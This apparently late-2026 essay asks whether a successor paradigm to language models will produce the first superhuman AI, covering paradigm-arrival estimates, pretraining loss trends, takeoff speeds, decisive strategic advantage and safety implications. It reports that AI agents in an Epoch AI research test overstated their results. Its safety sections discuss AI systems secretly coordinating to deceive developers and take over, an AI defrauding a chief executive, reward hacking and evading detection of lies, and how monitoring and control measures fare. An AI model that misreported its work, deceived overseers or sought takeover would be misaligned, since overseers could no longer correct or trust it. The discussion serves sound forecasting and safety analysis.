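Byrnes anticipated the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. He conceded that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but gave wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples of ideas that could have come much earlier. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize and might have an elegant proof.

AI has since helped prove the hypothesis. Byrnes's general point still holds, because the problem did stay open for so long. But the example now also supports the view that AI will find the next paradigm, which Byrnes thought unlikely. He expected language models to help with research the way ordinary software libraries do.

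One reader of the essay suggested a better version of the objection. Before anyone had the complete method, somebody would probably have a partial one that worked less well, which would give competitors time to notice and invest. Language models went through such a phase, and GPT-2 interested researchers years before ChatGPT was useful to the public. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years allows almost no time for such a phase.

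Other readers doubted that the brain's method is so different. The cortex, roughly like a transformer, might build a predictive model of the world. In that case, the missing abilities may come from other parts of the brain, and developers might be able to add them to a language model. One reader noted that several architectures, including Mamba, match the transformer without clearly beating it, and took this as a sign that most progress comes from scale. Another replied that these designs might have the same limit because they use the same approach. The reply is persuasive, since they all learn by predicting text.

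Byrnes's figure for computation is easier to check. One reader put the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A graphics card that performed 10¹⁴ operations a second would need

3 × 10²³ / 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 95 years. By this estimate, one card is too slow to be practical. But the same reader calculated that renting enough chips to do the work would cost about $200,000, falling to $30,000 within five years. A small company could afford either, so Byrnes could be wrong about the single card and still be right that training would be cheap. (Cheap training would also make the technology very hard to regulate.)

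A small team would also have to recognise that the method was promising. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little or even do harm in small training runs, and help only in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. If the next paradigm followed this pattern, only organisations with large data centres could find out how good it was. Byrnes's scenario requires a method that already looks impressive on modest hardware.

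### Byrnes in 2026

Byrnes told Doom Debates in early 2026 that, if pressed, he would admit to some surprise at how powerful language models had become. He had also stopped predicting that they would "plateau". He said language models could keep improving, as chess programs do at chess, without ever matching people in certain respects.

The most important of these is the ability to build new ideas on other new ideas indefinitely. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humanity started in a similar position and invented language, science and a global economy. He thinks the models would not do the same, because most of their knowledge is in their parameters, which stay fixed after training. A model might invent a mathematical concept and keep it in the text it is working on, but he doubts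 that it could develop a whole field that way, let alone thousands of years of science.

Byrnes's interviewer suggested letting a model take notes and retraining it every few days. Byrnes answered that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised data and training environments, with a strong emphasis on coding, so people should not assume other abilities will improve as fast. This warning is fair, but it does not explain why regular retraining would fail to move new knowledge into the model's parameters. Byrnes thinks a language model capable of open-ended learning would be less friendly and more ruthless than today's models.

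The first superhuman system might still be a language model, even if Byrnes is right that language models lack something important, because developers could add what is missing. Genewein and colleagues count learning after release as an evolution of the current paradigm, and a system that needed text to get started would have the same main source of knowledge as ChatGPT.

### Alexander's estimate

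Alexander offers a way to put dates on the next paradigm without knowing what it will be. Astral Codex Ten applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The mathematical version assumes that the present is a random moment in the paradigm's life. If the paradigm has lasted *t* years, it will last at least *s* more only if the present falls within the first *t*/(*t* + *s*) of its life. For a random moment, the probability of that is also

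*t* / (*t* + *s*).

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives it a 9/12, or 75%, chance of going three more years without an equally important successor. The chance that one arrives is therefore 25% within three years and 50% within nine, and there is a 10% chance that none arrives for another 81 years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within a little over five years and 50% within 16.

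Alexander mainly argues against people who say that AGI is too distant to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. He replies that they should still see a 25% chance of someone finding that paradigm within three to five years, about as long as people who believe in language models expect AGI to take.

The estimate depends on which landmarks one chooses. Alexander lists six, all picked in hindsight. Someone who thought the last great advance was extended reasoning, in 2024, would set *t* at two and expect an even chance of another by 2028. The rule gives mixed results when applied to the past. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given even odds of the next landmark by 1985, but deep learning did not arrive until 2010. In 2016 it would have given only a 14% chance of a new landmark within a year, but the transformer arrived in 2017. Neither result is improbable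 enough to refute the rule, and there are too few intervals to confirm it.

Research effort has also grown quickly, so the present is not a typical moment. Alexander thinks growth in the number of researchers has historically balanced the fact that new ideas get harder to find, and that the recent surge should bring the next paradigm sooner than the rule predicts. One way to allow for this is to apply the same formula to accumulated effort instead of years. The last column of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that effort has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and will keep growing at that rate.

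| Years from now | Chance of an equal advance, counting years | Chance, counting research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 47% |
| 9 | 50% | 84% |
| 27 | 75% | 99% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high for a rival to language models. Most of the new researchers and money have gone into language models, and an advance as important as the transformer could be a better design for them.

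A successor would also have to arrive before language models become superhuman. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. If that AI is a language model, the table gives an equal advance only a 10 to 20% chance of appearing first, and its developers would then have to make it superhuman within months. If language models need another decade to match top experts, or never do, a successor becomes much more likely.

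### Continuing from the same point

Alexander also argues that a new paradigm might hardly affect forecasts. Laboratories have little reason to gamble on alternatives while more computation still improves language models. If it stopped doing so, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried proposals they already had. Progress would then resume from the same point at about the same rate. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that delay to scaling up, and today's companies already have the data centres.

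Companies that now build language models might not have the right data for a new paradigm. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments were small, using perhaps 200,000 times less computation than the K2 flagship's training. If large models benefit in a similar way, though, a company that switched to learning from video or from an agent's own actions would keep its chips but lose much of what it had gained by improving its text data.

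Alexander's argument also assumes that the successor to language models will be about as efficient as one would expect from the old trend. A method like the one Byrnes describes would jump far ahead of that trend if it were run in a modern data centre. Extrapolating from language models is therefore reasonable if the next paradigm is an ordinary improvement, but badly misleading if it is a thousand times more efficient.

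Companies outside the leading laboratories are already working on alternatives to language models, as LeCun's and Silver's programmes show. But if Alexander is right about the leaders' incentives, those programmes will have far less computing power until language models stall.

### Whether scaling is stalling

The best public evidence on pretraining comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published log-perplexity measurements in November 2026 for models going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average penalty that pretraining is meant to reduce, so lower scores are better. OpenAI calculated it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The last column below converts each score into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token.

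| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-5.2's perplexity score was close to GPT-4's, and infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

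Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

So pretraining at OpenAI nearly stalled, and developers kept progress going by expanding a different stage of training. This partly supports Alexander, who expected companies to turn to other ideas if scaling stopped working. However, the developers didn't need a new paradigm, which suggests that a stall in one stage of training need not give outsiders much chance to overtake them.

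Pretraining then began to improve much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

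Part of the change may be a one-time recovery. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of OpenAI's measurement method. OpenAI concedes that its code sample is small, and a change in how its models divide text into tokens may also have affected the earlier scores.

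Anthropic's figures are some evidence that the improvement is not limited to one company or one sample. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan warns that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining kept improving but got less attention than reasoning and agents. This view somewhat overstates progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but it fits 2026 well. Even if gw is right about the cause of the jump, language models can still improve.

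It is less certain how long the rapid progress will last. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Cotra calculates that if AI's acceleration of research at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and that each company sped up only once. Anthropic may therefore have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, and AI-assisted research may have contributed less than METR's investigators believe. A single speedup would leave more time for a new paradigm to arrive than a compounding one would.

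All of these measurements are compatible with Byrnes's position, since he expects language models to keep improving. Measuring how well a model predicts OpenAI's code does not test whether it could build up a new science by itself.

### Expert opinion

Many AI researchers have doubted that present methods are enough to produce AGI. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve it.

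The survey result is weaker evidence for a successor than it first appears. Respondents could doubt that scaling was sufficient because they thought language models needed better memory or more reinforcement learning, without expecting a different paradigm to overtake them. The survey also came before the mathematical results of 2026, and AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics in the 2023 survey had already been wrong by about two decades.

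Byrnes describes nearly the opposite consensus among people who work on AI safety and governance. He guesses that more than 95% of them treat language models as being on a continuous path to superintelligence. He says many would agree that important changes in method are possible, but they answer every other question about the future as if they expected none. Safety researchers may have good reason to plan for the systems that already exist, so their choice of work is only weak evidence of which kind of AI they expect to become superhuman first.

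### Whether language models will find their own successor

Language models could lose their lead by becoming good enough at research to invent the paradigm that overtakes them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an early test of this ability by Epoch AI. AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

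The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. The agents' reports overstated these results. Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully match the human result. They already knew about the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

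The test compares AI with a single human success. Researchers who tried to improve training and failed published no method for Epoch AI to use, so a typical human attempt might also have scored badly. But finding a new paradigm is probably much harder than this task, because Self-Distillation Policy Optimization improves an existing kind of training and the agents could measure their progress on a defined problem.

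AI's success in mathematics is also an uncertain guide to whether it could find a new learning method. A proof checker shows almost immediately whether a proof is correct, but testing a learning method may require expensive experiments, and the results of small ones can be misleading for the reason Davidson gives. An agent that exaggerates its results makes the search harder, because people have to repeat its experiments before investing in the method.

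Language models could still bring their successor closer by helping human researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. If researchers choose the ideas and AI writes the code and runs the experiments, a laboratory can test many more alternatives. Most of that capacity belongs to companies that build language models, so they would be well placed to develop a successor that needed large data centres. The main way an outsider might develop one first is Byrnes's method, which would need little computing power.

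## How many contenders would be level when one becomes superhuman

The owner of the first superhuman AI might have rivals a few weeks behind or none for years. How much those rivals matter depends on how far behind they are and how long the leader needs to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to prevail over all others combined. The time the leader needs is called the window. A rival three months behind would be too late if the window were a week, but not if it were ten years. Contenders that become superhuman before the window closes are level for practical purposes.

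Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that the number of contenders depends on the speed of takeoff. As the research group AI Impacts summarises his terms, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Competing projects are usually at least months apart, so Bostrom expected a fast takeoff to finish before a second project began its own. A slow takeoff would leave time for several projects, and a moderate one might or might not.

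### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI could pull away from the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought that an AI would at some point improve its own design, use the better design to find further improvements, and soon be far more intelligent than anything else. He called this "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting it to take weeks or hours and to happen within one system.

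Hanson expected AI to develop more like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies and each invention helped others. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of gears, which led to steam engines and then to railways. Hanson accepted that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's. According to *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, he asked how fast a single AI system could grow relative to everything else at the time.

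How many contenders would be level depends on whether improvements spread between them. Yudkowsky argued that AI systems would find it very hard to share what they learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds other ideas on it. Their thoughts are then effectively in different languages, even if both AIs run the same program, and different architectures make translation harder still. He pointed out that someone writing a chess program in 2008 could get a database of games but not ready-made knowledge. He argued that changes to an AI's code would be just as hard to transfer, so an AI would keep its improvements and the further gains that built on them.

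Events so far support Hanson's view on sharing between AI projects. Yudkowsky was describing a field in which every project had its own architecture, but most of today's leading developers use transformers and borrow design details from one another. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, which is very close to the ready-made knowledge he thought nobody could buy. Some of this knowledge is reused across paradigms. For example, the *JEPA Dots* robot controller includes a ready-made language network.

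But Yudkowsky's argument still partly applies if the leader comes from an unfamiliar paradigm. A better way to train language models on proofs might be useless to a company copying a brain, and vice versa. A newcomer might therefore keep its lead longer than a language-model company would, because fewer rivals would use its method and be able to apply its discoveries quickly.

Yudkowsky also thought that sharing among AIs would do little for people. A biological brain can't install the improvements that AIs trade, so he compared humans in such an economy to a country where nobody can invest. Several AI systems could therefore be level while every human fell far behind.

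### Why progress might be gradual

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that AI would transform the world well before any project was in a position to dominate it. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than any growth in world output in modern history. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, probably, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output that long ago are very rough, but the better-documented past fits Christiano's pattern.

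His main reason is that somebody usually builds a worse version first. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that most technologies combine many small inventions and work fairly well without some of them. If engineers can do something well a year from now, they can probably do it slightly less well a little sooner. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows in several ways and improved over centuries.

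The same essay discusses two exceptions. Few people were working on powered flight, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row before anyone else caught up. The jump to the atomic bomb came from physics, since a chain reaction doesn't start until all the necessary parts are in place.

The development of language models looks much more like that of guns. Many well-funded companies work on them, and each model is a somewhat better version of an earlier one. Alternative paradigms are more like powered flight, because only a few small teams work on each. Byrnes's hypothetical brain-like method would also resemble the bomb if it did almost nothing until someone had worked out all of it. A sudden jump by one developer is therefore more plausible with an alternative paradigm than with language models.

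Gradual progress could still be very quick. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Tom Davidson's model, which is now several years old, predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

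### Whether a gradual takeoff could have one winner

Christiano once compared the future to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this description for the sake of argument and still gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage.

His argument starts from the history of war. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world. A 30-year lead was therefore sometimes decisive in the industrial era. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years, and technology companies sometimes have leads of that size.

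A project could get this far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use all published innovations plus its own secrets. The project with the most secrets has the most innovations to work with, so it makes new ones fastest and its lead grows. He thought a company could keep its secrets for long enough, because spying and leaks would not speed up nearly as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Rivals could unite against the leader, but he replied that a successful coalition would just be another project that might win.

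Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 secret ideas and its closest rival discovers 30 ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival needs less than four months to discover 90 ideas. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need 900 secret ideas.

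He compares two completely secretive projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one starts three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from published research, a strong wind is pushing both cars. The distance may still grow slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. Kokotajlo concludes that the more widely progress spreads among projects, the less likely a single winner is.

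One reader asked whether an actor's power to prevail might depend on its lead in ideas, and only indirectly on its lead in time. Kokotajlo thought this was possible. If so, acceleration that everybody shares can't by itself make a lead decisive, and the leader gains only from progress it keeps to itself. For example, a lead of 90 ideas that was too small to win a war before the acceleration would still be a lead of 90 ideas afterwards.

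Even after the correction, Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead to be the single winner. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company might not need to fight a government if it could gain control of one, for instance by lobbying with its AI's help.

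### How long takeoff might last

In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating all of a company's coding to superintelligence within one year, and a 60% chance within three. The group's model, run with his estimates, gave 26% and 43%. Lifland raised the figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

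Much of the uncertainty concerns whether AI research gets easier or harder as AI improves. The model tracks how much AI speeds up research and asks how long each doubling of that factor takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, ten doublings take

6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 19 months.

If each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, together they take about 13 years. The scenario *AI 2027* used a ratio of about 0.7. Counting only improvements in the AI's judgement about research, the December model had a median ratio of 1.2, but 38% of its simulations had a ratio below one.

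This is close to an argument Yudkowsky made in 2008. He thought that self-improvement would either fizzle out or explode, and that the diminishing returns needed for a steady path between the two were very unlikely. The AI Futures Project's model allows more room for such a path because it includes other sources of progress. If ideas get harder to find, companies can still buy more chips, so the explosion may slow without stopping.

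By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had added to their model the time it takes to retrain an AI after someone discovers a better algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. To allow for bottlenecks that the model might have left out, Brendan Halstead also made the step from automated coding to AI that matches top experts take at least six months in a quarter of his simulations.

The evidence from November suggested the opposite. Lifland and colleagues used a simple model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration. Their own forecasts also put the later milestones close together. They thought that AI might both fully automate AI research and match top experts at almost everything in 2027.

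Takeoff length is only a stand-in for the time needed to gain a decisive advantage. A company with a superintelligence might still need years to build factories or weapons, which would give rivals longer to catch up than these forecasts suggest. But a company might need less time than a full takeoff if a moderately superhuman system could already disable its rivals' computers.

### The gaps between today's developers

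Public gaps between the best language models can close within days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In August, Lifland and colleagues had estimated that the best score was rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, five points represented about four months of progress. But on 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. Because OpenAI closed the gap with a single release, the average rate of progress poorly predicted how long Anthropic would stay ahead.

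Chinese developers are further behind, by about four months on the same index, according to an analysis cited in the August update. Lifland and colleagues suspected that the index understated the gap. A four-month lag implied that a Chinese company already had a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and apparently none did. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a similar lag applies to them.

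These comparisons leave out unreleased models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models than the ones they sell. Suppose one company releases each model as soon as it is ready, while another first uses its best model internally for six months. If their public models were tied, the second company would be six months ahead. Its lead could grow if its private model was speeding up its research.

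METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. If a rival continued at the old rate, Anthropic's lead would grow by a year every year, measured at the rival's pace. But OpenAI's pretraining also improved much faster in 2026, so Anthropic's closest competitor may well have been accelerating too. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he did not expect any company to get as far ahead as the fictional leader in *AI 2027*.

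A follower could catch up faster through theft than through its own research. In November Lifland and colleagues warned that if a company soon trained an AI able to automate AI research, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's parameters. With the parameters, a follower would only need enough chips to run the model. Theft would add a contender with the same kind of AI as the leader's.

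### A simple model of arrivals

A little probability shows why the number of companies and the number of paradigms could come out so differently. Suppose that after the leader becomes superhuman, followers reach the same level at random times, at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance that none arrives within *w* years is

exp(−*rw*),

and the average number that do arrive is *rw*. The table compares two kinds of follower.

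| Followers | Assumed rate (*r*) | None within a month | None within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using the leader's paradigm | 4 a year | 72% | 2% |
| Companies using a different paradigm | 0.2 a year | 98% | 82% |

Both rates are assumptions. A rate of four a year means one follower every three months on average, which is plausible given the gaps between language-model developers. A rate of 0.2 a year means one every five years on average. Alexander's rule of thumb gives a 10% chance that a paradigm as important as the transformer will appear within a year, or a rate of about 0.1, so 0.2 is fairly generous to the alternatives.

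If the leader needs only a month to gain a decisive advantage, there is a 70% chance that no rival catches up in time, whether it uses the same paradigm or a different one. If the leader needs a year, that chance falls to between 1 and 2%, and on average four companies with similar systems catch up. Within that year, there is about an 80% chance that the leader has at least one rival and that all its rivals use the same paradigm as it does. The chance that a second paradigm has arrived is only 18%.

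A second paradigm would have an even chance of arriving within a year only if *r* were about 0.7, or one arrival every 17 months. At the original rate of 0.2, the window would have to last about three and a half years for an even chance. The number of paradigms therefore depends heavily on how long takeoff lasts. Suppose the window is as uncertain as Lifland's takeoff forecast from December 2025, with a 30% chance of lasting six months, a 30% chance of two years and a 40% chance of five. The chance of a second paradigm is then 38%, and about two-thirds of that comes from the five-year case.

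Uncertainty about the rate also raises the chance that the leader is alone. If similar companies are equally likely to arrive at a rate of one a year or seven a year, the average is still four, but the chance that none arrives within a year rises from 2% to 18%, almost entirely because of the slower rate. A forecaster who knows only the average gap between past releases could therefore be much too confident that a similar company will arrive within a year.

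The formula also makes Kokotajlo's correction easy to see. If everybody's research becomes ten times faster, *r* rises tenfold. If the leader also needs only a tenth of the time to gain a decisive advantage, *w* falls to a tenth of its value, and *rw* stays the same. A faster takeoff reduces the number of level contenders only if the leader's window shrinks by a larger factor than its rivals speed up, which might happen if the leader kept its best AI to itself.

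The model assumes that arrivals are independent and that the leader does nothing to affect them, and neither is likely to be true. One leaked method could bring several companies to the same level in a week. The leader could slow its rivals by buying up chips or sabotaging their work, or speed them up by selling access to its AI, which they could use for research.

The rate of four a year also applies only if many developers are already using the winning paradigm. If a small company became superhuman with a method nobody else was using, the language-model developers would have to learn the method before they could follow. If one of them managed this every two years on average, the newcomer would have a 61% chance of still being the only one using the method after a year. The language-model developers might learn it faster than that, because they would have a strong incentive to and already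 own most of the chips.

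## What several kinds of AI would mean for safety

If a newcomer built the first superhuman AI with a method nobody else was using, safety researchers would have little experience with it, because most of them have studied language models. But a new kind of AI might be free of flaws that all language models share. Whether having several kinds of AI makes AI safer depends on how failures spread, which safety methods still work on the new system, how AI systems interact, and which kind arrives first.

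### Shared failure

Hubinger predicted in 2020 that advanced AI systems would be very alike. One of the four consequences he expected for safety was that they would all be aligned or all misaligned, so people with aligned AI would be unlikely to have to fight misaligned AI. Shah asked why misaligned systems would have the same wrong goals. Hubinger replied that many would be copies, that further training tends to preserve a model's existing goals, and that similar training methods would favour similar shortcuts.

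Hubinger also expected similar systems to cooperate easily, which would make disasters caused by failed bargaining less likely. Shah pointed out that humans are very similar to one another and still go to war. Even two identical systems could conflict if each wanted money for itself. Hubinger accepted that some conflict would remain, but thought the worst bargaining risks came from aligned and misaligned systems coexisting.

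The third was that people would get less warning of deception. If rival systems had different goals, an AI secretly working against its developers might have to act before it was strong enough to succeed, and people would see the failed attempt. Systems with the same goals could wait and then act together.

Shah listed five ways people might still be warned:

- An incompetent AI does something obviously bad.
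- A misaligned AI tries to deceive people and gets caught.
- An AI that is about to be replaced gambles on a plan that will probably fail.
- A person demonstrates that an AI is misaligned.
- Another AI demonstrates it.

Shah thought similarity would clearly reduce only the last. Hubinger answered that a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle, and that an AI has less reason to gamble if its replacement will have the same goals. They also disagreed about what counts as a warning. Shah would accept a laboratory result that persuaded experts, while Hubinger meant a system in use that had caused real harm.

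Another participant compared the situation to a mutiny, in which sailors hide their plans until enough of them have joined. Shah agreed that the first attempt to take over the world might succeed, but expected smaller deceptions before then, such as an AI tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. This is a good reason to expect some warning, though a small fraud might not persuade governments to do anything as drastic as stopping development.

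Finally, Hubinger concluded that aligning the first advanced system would be critical, since later systems would copy it or be built with its help. Shah objected that later systems need not inherit the first one's faults if developers could learn from them. Hubinger expected many organisations to copy a successful method even after it had shown safety problems.

If several paradigms coexisted, most of these consequences would be weaker. One reader of Hubinger's argument imagined developers who could align language models but not agents trained by reinforcement learning. People with helpful language models might then face a rogue reinforcement learning agent. But the two kinds of AI would find it harder to conspire, and a failure in one might lead people to investigate the other.

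A small calculation shows when this variety would help. Suppose that any kind of AI has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that disaster follows if every kind is. With one kind, the risk is 10%. With two kinds that fail independently, there is a 1% chance that both are misaligned and an 18% chance that exactly one is. If *c* is the chance that a single misaligned kind causes disaster despite the aligned one, the total risk is

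0.01 + 0.18*c*.

This is below 10% only if *c* is less than one half. The threshold is the same for any initial risk, as long as both kinds are equally risky. If the second kind instead has a 50% chance of being misaligned, the total becomes 0.05 + 0.5*c*, which is below 10% only if *c* is below 10%. Adding a second kind of AI is therefore a poor safeguard if the second kind is much harder to align, or if one misaligned system can do irreversible damage before anyone stops it.

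The case for variety is stronger for ordinary security failures. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million AI agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, one agent could lead to a million in 20 steps. A system that processed images differently might not respond to the same manipulation. Hammond and colleagues recommend using a more varied set of models, but leading language models share so many errors that using models from different developers may not add much variety.

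### Which safety methods would transfer

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explicitly assumes that the current paradigm will continue. If progress within that paradigm stalled, the plan would become less useful, but the danger would also shrink. If a new paradigm replaced it, many parts of the plan would no longer be appropriate, and the company would have to fundamentally rethink its approach.

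However, the plan defines the current paradigm broadly, as learning and search that use growing amounts of computation and data. That definition covers both ChatGPT and AlphaGo, so some of the plan's methods might still work if what AI systems learn from changes.

| Safety method | What it relies on | Prospects with a different learning paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the system's written reasoning | Reasoning in language | Poor if the system plans in lists of numbers |
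| Training it on a description of good conduct | Understanding the description and having learned human behaviour from text | Poor without language; uncertain if the system learns language later |
| Using AI to help people judge its work | Helpers that understand the work and are trustworthy | Uncertain, especially if the system keeps learning |
| Examining its internal workings | Internal activity that researchers can record and interpret | Tools for neural networks might transfer; findings about particular models might not |
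| Limiting its access to computers and monitoring its actions | Control over its surroundings | Good in principle, but harder with a more capable system |

The last method transfers best because it treats the AI like an employee who might be untrustworthy. A company can restrict which files an employee opens without knowing how they think. But these restrictions only limit the damage from a misaligned system. They don't make it want to help people, and Google DeepMind's plan notes that wanting to help matters if the system's job is to align its successor.

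Steven Byrnes expects a more brain-like paradigm to overtake language models, and he thinks it would be much harder to align. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he attributes the generally good behaviour of language models to pretraining. A model trained on helpful answers written by people becomes more likely to write such answers itself, and in this way it picks up human habits and values along with human abilities.

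He illustrates the importance of pretraining with invented figures for a difficult proof. A network with random parameters might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing the proof. Pretraining might raise the chance to 0.1%, training on human preferences to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checked answers to 30%. On these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the improvement, and later training mostly selects among things the model could already do.

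A brain-like AI would learn about people without imitating them. In Byrnes's example, an observer with no social instincts who sees a man queue for ice cream learns how to get ice cream, but gains no desire to behave like the man. The AI's desires would depend on its reward function, the part of its program that scores outcomes. Reward functions often have loopholes. One program meant to play Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. If developers punished an AI whenever they caught it lying, it could learn to avoid getting caught.

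The AI would also keep changing after its developers had tested it. Byrnes imagines one that has spent six months planning a new company. A supervisor who checks one decision in a thousand may need to learn most of what the AI has learned to understand even one of them. Supervision would therefore take far more work than one would expect from so few checks.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) extends the argument to any AI that can go far beyond human knowledge. Byrnes thinks AI can do impressive things only by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve a goal. In his view, imitation can't take a system far enough, and he expects goal-directed search to make it ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent this. So he would expect a superhuman language model to be dangerous too. When Doom Debates pressed him for a probability of doom, he said 90%.

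One reader replied that developers could keep training an AI's character while it learned. People interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often reinforces those values, and an AI might do the same. Byrnes answered that an AI making centuries' worth of discoveries would need some way to decide which ideas to keep. He thinks it would have to judge them by their results, and that the influence of its original training would gradually fade. The reader also questioned whether imitation and goal-seeking were the only possibilities, since people also learn from random events that surprise them.

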